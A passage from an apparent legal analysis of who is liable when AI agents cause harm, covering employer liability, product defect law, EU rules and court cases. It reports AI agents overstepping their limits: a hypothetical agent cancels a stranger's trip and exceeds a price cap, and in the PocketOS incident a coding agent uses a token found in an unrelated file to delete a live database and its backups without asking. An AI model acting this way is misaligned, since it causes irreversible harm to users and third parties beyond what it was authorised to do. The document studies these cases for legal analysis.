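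That answer is reasonable for the travel company, since it could not see what Mara had typed to her AI agent. But Mara does not necessarily owe the band $20,000. Someone who knocks over a neighbor's vase has broken it, but she usually has to pay only if she was careless. Mara might also be liable if she had promised the band to leave its bookings alone. Otherwise, the band can recover its money only under a rule that covers losses nobody intended.

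Even if the cancellation counts as Mara's act, the provider could still be liable to the band for its own conduct in supplying an AI agent that could cancel other people's trips without asking. The band would have to prove that the provider breached a duty and overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate pure economic loss. The model developer is less directly involved, since it did not decide what the AI agent could do in a travel account.

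Under the tool category, Mara bears the $4,800 unless she has a claim against the provider. The category doesn't affect the $90 commission, because the provider arranged and collected it for itself.

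## Does a business answer for an AI agent as for an employee?

If Mara's AI agent is only a tool, the band can recover its $20,000 only if someone was careless or broke a promise. By contrast, when a courier knocks down a cyclist while delivering parcels, the courier's employer must usually compensate the cyclist, even if it chose and trained the courier well. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is the most familiar form of vicarious liability, and some scholars want courts to apply it to businesses that use AI.

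### Employees, contractors and the scope of a job

Under the Restatement of Agency, an employer is liable for torts an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. A restaurant can tell its cook which recipe to follow and how thinly to slice the onions, but a plumber it hires to fix the sink decides how to do the repair.

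A plumber hired by a restaurant is an independent contractor, so the restaurant usually doesn't have to pay if he carelessly floods the shop next door. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and at how much control the customer exercised. An older version of the Restatement adds factors such as how skilled the work is, how long the relationship lasts and whether the parties think of it as employment.

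Scope of employment is broader than actual authority. A courier whose boss has forbidden speeding is still making a delivery when he speeds, so the employer is liable if he crashes. He is outside the scope of employment if he drives to another town to see a friend.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) applied employer liability very broadly. A drunken Coast Guard seaman, returning at night to his ship in a floating drydock, turned some valves on the dock wall. Water poured in and damaged both the dock and the ship. A federal appeals court held the government liable, although the seaman was not trying to serve it, because misbehavior by returning sailors is a characteristic risk of running a ship. The court indicated that it would have decided differently if he had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

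Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, collects the usual reasons for making a blameless employer pay for harm an employee causes. The employer can insure against the loss, liability gives it a reason to choose and train people carefully, and the employee may have no money to compensate the victim. The last reason is even stronger for AI agents, which never have money of their own.

An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising someone. Claims for negligent selection and negligent supervision can cover contractors as well as employees. Gabison and Xian would apply them to a business that picks an unsuitable AI agent or fails to supervise the one it uses. They think an AI agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday, because it could do more harm. That seems right in general,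 but booking a holiday can be riskier than it looks if the AI agent can also access other people's reservations.

### Diamantis's employed algorithm

In 2015 a robot at a car plant entered an area it was not supposed to enter and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, points out that her husband could not simply allege that one of the companies had killed her. He had to find an earlier careless act that had indirectly led to her death, and the case was still going when Diamantis wrote.

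A corporation has no body, so the law treats its employees' acts as its own. The usual justification is that the corporation controls their work and benefits from it. Diamantis (2022) argues in *Employed Algorithms* that the same is true of the algorithms a corporation runs. Under the paper's test, a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation is then liable for harm "just as if the algorithm were a human employee".

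The best argument for this is that a business shouldn't be able to avoid liability by automating a job. Diamantis says some corporations are already automating for that purpose. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, asks why a company would keep hiring human writers, lawyers or doctors if software were cheaper and also freed the company from liability for mistakes. It makes no difference to the band whether a clerk or a program cancelled the trip.

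In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady argues that the comparison with employees is misleading because an employee can depart from what the company wants, while a company's AI system is an extension of the company's own design. Brady concludes that the law should treat the system as part of the company. This works fairly well for a company that builds its own closed system, the case Brady has in mind. It works less well for a hotel that rents an AI agent from a provider, which in turn rents the model from a developer, because the hotel designed very little of what the system does.

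Diamantis (2023) does not seem to think the problem of holding businesses vicariously liable for AI has been solved. *Vicarious Liability for AI* sets out criteria for any such scheme, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement of explainable software, but most of the available schemes do not meet them.

### Lior's servant

Lior would treat AI systems as servants, the old legal word for employees, and make their human principals strictly liable for the harm the systems cause. She admits there is "something inherently false" about the analogy. She adopts it for its liability rule and says explicitly that calling the system an agent gives it no rights or duties. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she still holds that AI has not displaced respondeat superior or the other traditional tort doctrines.

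Lior's version is broader than Diamantis's because the principal can be the system's owner, operator, designer, trainer, programmer or user, and need not be a corporation. Who counts as the principal depends on who supervised the system and could direct it. Suppose a malfunctioning security robot runs over an infant in a mall's parking lot. The mall is probably the principal if it chose the robot's route and could monitor it remotely. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, Lior would hold the mall and the designer "jointly and severally" liable, meaning that the victim could collect the full amount from either.

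Lior supports this with rules on people who appoint a legal agent together, but the French and Louisiana provisions she cites make those people liable to their legal agent, not to a stranger whom the legal agent injures. The mall and the designer also never appointed the robot together. Ordinary tort law would be a better basis for joint liability, at least where both companies were careless.

She also opposes a statute that names the principal in advance, because control varies from case to case. Deciding case by case is fairer to a company that had little control over a particular accident. But she supports strict liability partly because the principal can buy insurance, and a company may not buy enough if it learns only after an accident that it was the principal.

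### Which company is the employer?

Courts have dealt with a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith*, a 1946 British case, a harbor board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships. The driver carelessly injured a man. The firm could tell the driver which cargo to move, but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held that the harbor board was still the driver's employer and had to pay, even though the hire contract described him as the firm's employee.

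By that reasoning, the provider is the most likely employer of an AI agent. A deployer usually decides what work to give it, while the provider's instructions and tools largely determine how it does the work. The deployer is more likely to count as the employer if it writes the detailed instructions, connects the tools and decides which steps need approval. A consumer who types one sentence has about as much control as the firm that told the crane driver which cargo to move. A test based on control may encourage companies to give up control, but that problem also arises with human employees.

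Chains of AI agents make this question harder to answer. In the systems Gabison and Xian describe, an AI agent called an orchestrator divides a job among other AI agents, which may come from different companies. Gabison and Xian think a person who chooses a bad orchestrator may be liable for negligent selection. If the orchestrator then chooses a bad subagent, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision, because the person did not make that choice.

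For vicarious liability, Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control over the system. That assumption is less plausible further down the chain because, as they acknowledge, the principal may deal only with the orchestrator and have little ability to direct or monitor the rest. If Mara's AI agent had sent the cancellation job to another company's AI agent, that company would look much more like her provider's contractor than its employee.

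Gabison and Xian expect courts to hold several companies jointly and severally liable when nobody can separate their contributions to the harm. A court might also infer carelessness from the accident itself if the system is too opaque to examine. They recommend that the companies agree beforehand on how to divide such losses. Such an agreement would help the companies settle with each other, but it couldn't reduce what they owe the band, which never signed it.

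### What did the software do wrong?

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another has committed. A court in Washington, D.C., which Lior quotes in a footnote, held that "the master's liability is limited to that of the servant". If a courier was driving carefully and a cyclist swerved into him, his employer owes nothing. An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a tort, and there is no liability to pass on to the business that uses it. This is the most serious obstacle to applying the existing doctrine unchanged.

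The natural approach is to ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been negligent. Negligence doesn't depend much on the defendant's state of mind, since courts compare the conduct with a reasonable person's. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, favor objective standards like this for AI, partly because rules that depend on intention might let people escape liability by using AI.

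Comparing an AI agent to an employee is sometimes easy. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. An office worker who did that would obviously have been careless. It is harder to judge an AI agent that reads 10,000 pages in a minute and misses one important line. A person might have caught the line but would have needed weeks, and it isn't obvious which of these facts should matter to a court. The comparison probably works best for jobs that people already do, such as booking travel.

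Torts that require intent, such as fraud, are harder to attribute to a business. Diamantis has proposed inferring the necessary mental state from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or software carried it out. Gervais and Nay make a similar argument, according to the law firm Jones Walker: courts already infer intent from what people do and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A company whose AI agent made the same false statement to 5,000 customers, and which profited from it, would have trouble explaining it as an accident, though a single false statement would be much weaker evidence of intent.

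Holding a business liable for an AI agent as if it were an employee requires a court to pretend that the software is a person for that one purpose. Courts use many legal fictions, especially in corporate liability, but a judge who adopted this one would be extending the law. A legislature could do this more openly by making a business liable for an AI agent's act whenever it would have been liable for the same act by a human employee.

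### A worker with no private life

Cheong and colleagues think respondeat superior fails for AI agents because its tests for the scope of employment don't carry over to them. Courts often decide whether an employee was still on the job by looking at human failings and motives. Drunkenness may fall within the scope of a seaman's job, as in *Bushey*, but not a truck driver's. An AI agent doesn't get drunk or tired, and it has no personal errands.

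Lior argues that the same fact makes the doctrine easy to apply. A human employee divides her time between her employer's work and her own affairs, but an AI system has no affairs of its own and works for someone from the moment it is switched on, so everything it does would be within the scope of employment. A business would then be liable for more of what its AI agents do than of what its staff do. That could be acceptable, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that automating a job should leave liability unchanged.

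*Bushey* offers a better answer than either of these. The court asked, in effect, whether this kind of accident is characteristic of this kind of business, and did not require the seaman to have been serving his employer. AI agents also have characteristic accidents, such as misreading instructions and inventing facts. Lior also worries about "excessive loyalty", where a system takes extreme steps to finish its task. Cancelling a stranger's trip while booking a flight seems to fit that description.

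Some conduct would still fall outside the business's responsibility. If an employee of Mara's provider secretly used its AI agent to harass a former girlfriend, the provider could argue that this had nothing to do with its business. Hacking is a closer case. Lior would temporarily treat the hacker as the principal, but because hackers can rarely be found, she would often let victims recover from the designer or manufacturer. The *Bushey* approach gives much the same result for prompt injection, because it is now a well-known risk of having AI agents read web pages.

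Cheong and colleagues accept the basic idea behind respondeat superior, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. But they object to its test for scope of employment, which a court could fix without abandoning the doctrine.

### Air Canada and Google

Tribunals and courts have held companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people without treating the systems as employees. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount. The tribunal awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 difference between the full and discounted fares,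 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. It gave no reason, and the law on servants is roughly the opposite, since employers are liable for them. The tribunal could have cited that rule when it rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Instead it treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care.

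The case is therefore about a company's own negligence. Air Canada might have won if it had shown that it tested the chatbot thoroughly, whereas an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful. In practice the difference may be small, because Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked and the tribunal seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer.

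*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it came from an online small-claims tribunal, not a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially.

The German ruling on Google has much fuller reasoning. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had linked two publishing companies to firms that trick people into paid subscriptions. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), none of the web pages listed as sources made that connection, and the first didn't mention the publishers at all.

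German courts normally hold a search engine liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court instead put Google in the stricter category of direct liability. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that no source contained. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to hold responsible, since the websites had never made the false claims. It rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links.

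The publishers won a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no compensation. They failed to get two of the statements banned. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google is set to appeal.

Treating the software as an employee might have helped the publishers less if they had sued for compensation. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for a worker's tort by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. American employers have no such defense to respondeat superior. The German defense is less useful to a company if the court treats the AI system's output as the company's own statement.

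Two weeks earlier, a higher court in Hamm had reached a similar result about a chatbot on a cosmetic medicine company's website. The court rejected the company's defense that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. That judgment was not final either, and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

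On June 1, days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents. Those claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings may be compatible. Vetrugno, who sees the German courts converging, says that any company now "owns" whatever its generative system tells the public, but the two rulings make it too early to say that.

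*Moffatt* and the Munich ruling are both about false statements that a company displayed on its own website. An AI agent that cancels a booking in another company's system, on a customer's behalf, has not published anything for its provider. The Munich court's emphasis on control would still help the band if it sued the provider, which built the AI agent and could have changed it, but would help much less if the band sued Mara.

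### The band's $20,000

If Mara was booking her own trip, she is unlikely to be the employer. Consumers can be employers, as when they hire nannies, but Mara had no control over how the provider's system did its work. The proposals differ more when Mara runs a tour-management company that uses the AI agent all day to book travel for clients.

| Approach | Mara as a consumer | Mara's company | The provider |
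|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employment test, by analogy | Not the employer | The employer only if it directs how the AI agent works | The most likely employer |
| Diamantis | Not covered, since she is not a corporation | The employer if its control is substantial; it clearly benefits | Probably the employer |
| Lior | Possibly a principal, but her control was slight | Probably a principal, perhaps jointly with the provider | Probably a principal |
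| Negligent selection or supervision | Liable only if she was careless | Liable only if careless, but a court would expect more of it | Liable only if careless |

Identifying an employer for the AI agent would not guarantee that the band recovers its $20,000, even if a court accepted Diamantis's or Lior's proposal in full. If a human clerk at a travel agency had cancelled the booking by mistake while reserving Mara's flight, the mistake would fall within the scope of employment because the clerk was doing assigned work. But the band lost only money, and courts often refuse to hold a careless stranger liable for pure economic loss. If the clerk would owe the band nothing, neither would the agency, and the same would be true if software had done the clerk's job.

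The band's position is much better if it is a client of Mara's company. The company has probably promised to manage the band's travel with reasonable care, and a contract can cover financial losses that negligence law would not. The company would struggle to defend giving an AI agent the login to a shared account without requiring anyone to approve cancellations. It would then owe the band the $20,000 and could try to recover it from the provider. Hiring the provider as an independent contractor probably wouldn't release the company, because a business usually can't escape its own promise to a client by handing the work to somebody else.

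Respondeat superior helps less with Mara's own losses. If the AI agent counts as the provider's employee, she could argue that the provider is liable for the agent's carelessness in buying the $4,800 fare. But her loss is also purely economic, so she too would do better with a contract claim. The provider would keep the $90 commission because it collected the money itself and no employee's wrong was involved.

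## Is an AI agent a product that can be defective?

A court can hold a business liable for its AI agent as it would for an employee only if the agent committed a legal wrong, but software has no legal duties to breach. In a product liability case, the court instead considers whether the product was defective. If a new car's brakes fail and the driver breaks her arm, she can sue the carmaker without proving that anyone at the factory was careless. She has to prove that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused her injury.

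American lawyers have mostly argued about whether software counts as a product. For AI agents, the type of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a claim. Product liability developed to compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but Mara and the band lost only money.

### Defendants and defects

In the United States, a person injured by a defective product can usually sue any business that helped bring it to market, from the maker of a component to the shop that sold it. Bystanders can sue too, so the band would not need to have bought the AI agent. The provider would be like the manufacturer, and the model developer would be like the maker of a component. Mara supplied nothing, so the band could not bring this kind of claim against her.

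American law recognizes manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch. The maker is liable for it no matter how carefully it ran the factory. A design defect affects every unit. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that users would not otherwise know about.

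Courts have two tests for a design defect, and states differ on which they use. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. Many states also require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Although liability for defective products is called strict, this requirement often brings a design claim close to negligence, since a company that passed up a cheap and obvious safeguard has usually been careless.

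### One bad booking in 10,000

These categories suit products that behave much the same way each time. An AI agent may not, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the web pages they process keep changing. Suppose the AI agent Mara uses stays within the user's price limit in 9,999 out of 10,000 bookings, and her booking is the exception.

A bottling company that sells one cracked bottle in 10,000 is liable to whoever gets cut by it. Mara could argue by analogy that her booking departed from what the provider intended. If courts accepted this, the provider would have to pay for every such error, however good its system was. But the cracked bottle differs physically from the others, while Mara's AI agent ran the same code and model as everyone else's. Because the variation is part of the design, a court would probably treat the mistake as a question of design, and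 Mara would have to show that something was wrong with the system as a whole. A botched update that reached only some users would be a better example of a manufacturing defect in software.

Mara can make a good case for defective design by pointing to safeguards the provider left out, without explaining why the model exceeded her limit. The provider could have added a few lines of ordinary code to compare the price with the limit before any payment, and that check would work the same way every time. It could also have required confirmation before the AI agent cancelled anything it had not booked, though this would occasionally interrupt the user. ChatGPT Agent already asked for approval at checkout in 2025, which is decent evidence that such steps are feasible.

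A claim against the model developer is harder. If Mara argues that the model should have followed "under $600" more reliably, she needs an expert to identify a change in training that would have achieved this without making the model worse at other things.

The provider might reply that its AI agent makes fewer mistakes than human travel agents. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, courts and scholars disagree about whether to define defects in autonomous systems by average performance, inherent risk or user control. Average performance is relevant to whether the AI agent should be on sale at all, but it seems a poor answer to a complaint about a missing price check, since even a car that is safer than most can have a defect such as a badly placed fuel tank.

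The consumer expectations test might suit Mara better, because an ordinary user expects a $600 limit to hold. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts reserve the test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, so it is less useful if a malicious web page tricks the AI agent, since few people know how well software should resist that. The test could also protect users less over time if they come to expect AI agents to make expensive mistakes.

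A warning claim would be weaker. The provider probably told Mara that AI can make mistakes, although a useful warning would have mentioned that the AI agent could exceed a price limit or cancel other people's bookings in a shared account. The band would not have seen a warning shown on Mara's screen.

### Is software a product?

American courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability, according to Lanphear, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith. The Restatements of tort law, which many courts follow, were written with physical goods in mind. The Second Restatement gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. The Third defines a product as "tangible personal property" sold for use or consumption, includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way, and excludes services.

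A well-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the chatbots. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

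The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service. She noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. An appeals court, for example, had refused to apply product liability to the ideas in video games and films that allegedly led a teenager to kill. But other courts had distinguished an app's content from its design. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver, and a Florida court held that the app was a product for that claim.

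Garcia objected to the app's content, specifically sexual conversations and what the chatbots wrote about suicide. She also objected to its design, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made the characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

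Conway let the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment go ahead, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, which the Constitution might have protected.

Conway's treatment of Google is relevant to model developers. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied computing services that the app needed to run. Conway found these allegations sufficient, but contrasted them with an earlier case in which a seat maker had designed car seats together with the carmaker and that was not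 enough. A model developer that sells the same access to every customer would probably be closer to the seat maker, in which case the band would have to prove that the model itself was defective.

No court decided whether the Character.AI app was defective. Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit in January 2026, and Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

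Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that product status remained an open question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says the ruling confirms that courts are extending design-based claims to AI. Conway held that the app was a product for the design claims, which is more than Mondaq's description suggests. But she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

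The distinction between content and design should help people who sue over AI agents, since a request to cancel a booking is clearly an action, not an idea or a work of fiction. But the argument that the company supplies a service is stronger for an agent that books travel than for an app that tells stories, because people used to pay travel agencies for the same work.

### After Garcia

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a "switch in mindset from service to product" in the courts, but it is far from complete. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court would not extend product liability to social media. The plaintiffs won without it, so whether something counts as a product may matter less when there is good evidence of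 negligence.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

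Workday takes the opposite position in *Mobley*, saying it sells a product, not a service. Each company chose the description that reduces its own liability. An AI agent's provider might want to tell Mara that it is not her legal agent because it only sells a tool, and tell the band that the tool is a service. A court might allow this, since the two claims rest on different legal definitions, but the provider would seem less credible.

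### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product however the company supplies it, including subscription software that runs on the company's own servers. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so an e-book with bad advice is not covered. Free and open-source software is also exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

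The new directive (2024/2853) took effect in December 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. The 1985 directive still governs older products. An AI agent released earlier could arguably come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the drafters wanted such a product to count as newly supplied. Replacing the underlying model might qualify if it changed what the agent does in a way the provider had not foreseen and made the agent riskier.

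Each EU country must pass its own law to apply the directive, but it cannot make the rules stricter or looser unless the directive allows it. Countries decide how to calculate compensation and whether it includes pain and suffering, and they can limit one of the defenses. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble distinguishes safety from fitness for use. This could be a problem for Mara, apart from the type of loss, because a company could argue that an AI agent that overspends is a bad product but not an unsafe one.

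The directive directly addresses software that changes after sale. A court must consider a product's ability to learn, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. The provider of an AI agent therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do what it did. Listing everything that might go wrong would not make a defective agent safe either.

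Several companies can be liable for the same harm. If a defective model makes the finished AI agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the provider or the model developer. The model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the provider's design or instructions, such as the lack of a confirmation step. A deployer is generally not liable merely for using an AI agent, but it becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

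### Proving the defect

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but under the directive, those who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the company to compile documents for the case and to present evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Judges must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

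The court presumes that a product was defective if the company does not disclose what it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The first presumption also gives companies a reason to keep good records. The preamble's example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An AI agent that wipes a hard drive when its user asks it to rename a file might be the software equivalent. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

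There is also a presumption for cases that are too technical to prove in the usual way. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. That seems a fair compromise, because the company has the logs and the engineers, although lawyers will probably argue for years about what counts as "excessive difficulties".

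A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot use this defense if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Most providers can change their AI agents at any time, so the defense will rarely be available to them.

The more useful defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Countries can remove this defense for certain types of product. For AI agents, its success depends largely on how broadly a court describes the defect. If the defect is that Mara's AI agent bought that $4,800 fare, nobody could have predicted it. If the defect is that AI agents sometimes ignore limits, every provider already knows about it. The broader description seems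 right, because a price check would prevent all such errors without anyone having to predict each one.

The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award, but a hacker's involvement does not reduce what the company owes. Companies cannot limit this liability by contract. Claimants generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The final limit is ten years from the product's release, or 25 for some injuries that emerge slowly.

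### Which losses count

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. The preamble expressly excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss, unless the economic loss follows from damage that the directive covers.

| What the AI agent does | Can the victim recover under the directive? |
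|---|---|
| Deletes someone's family photos, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes photos that the owner can download again for free | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| Ruins someone's laptop, used both at home and for work | Yes |
| Deletes someone's files, used both at home and for work | No |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No |
| Buys an overpriced ticket or cancels a booking | No, because the loss is purely economic |

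The drafters excluded data with any professional use because they feared too many lawsuits. If a freelance designer's AI agent ruins her laptop, she could claim for the laptop but not for the client work stored on it, which may be worth far more.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

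The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token (a kind of password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

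Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The lost data "was eventually recovered", according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

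When Crane asked the AI agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The Verge sensibly advises caution about details from the chatbot. A model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and may not reflect what caused the action. A court would learn more from the logs and the token's permissions.

Crane's complaints amount to a list of alternative designs. He wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that software cannot complete by itself, issue tokens that allow only one kind of operation, and store backups separately from the original data. He also criticizes Cursor for relying on written instructions to the model as a safety barrier. These changes all look feasible, so PocketOS would have a respectable case under the risk-utility test. It could add that Railway gave no warning about the token when Crane created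 it, although Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The companies would reply that PocketOS left the token where an AI agent could find it.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. That emphasis fits the defect tests, because a missing confirmation step is much easier to prove than a fault in a language model.

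PocketOS could not recover under the European directive, even if the new rules had applied and it had strong evidence of a defect, because it is a company and used the data for work. A person running a rental business alone could not recover either, because that data would also be used for work. Nor could travelers who lost money because their car wasn't there, since theirs would be pure economic loss. Excluding professional data limits the number of claims, but it also leaves most of what coding agents work on uncovered.

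Under American law too, PocketOS would probably have to rely on its contracts. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on oil tankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court refused to let the companies that had chartered the ships recover repair costs and lost income through product liability, because contract law already covers products that don't work properly. Most states have a similar economic loss rule, though the exceptions vary. PocketOS could argue that the AI agent damaged separate property, the database, but it is not clear that courts would treat data this way. A contract claim would also be difficult, because software companies usually limit their liability to customers. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails", and PocketOS could argue that this was a promise Cursor broke.

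### A bill that would cover financial loss

The proposed AI LEAD Act would close much of this gap. US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the manufacturer if the car is defective. The bill would define AI systems as products and allow four kinds of claim in federal court: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Lanphear points out that it has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This may not matter much for AI agents if courts would treat occasional errors as a design question anyway.

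The most important change for AI agents is the definition of harm, which includes "financial or reputational injury". Mara's overspending and the band's lost $20,000 could both qualify. A court could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. Breaking a relevant safety law would establish a defect, while complying would only be evidence in the company's favor. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

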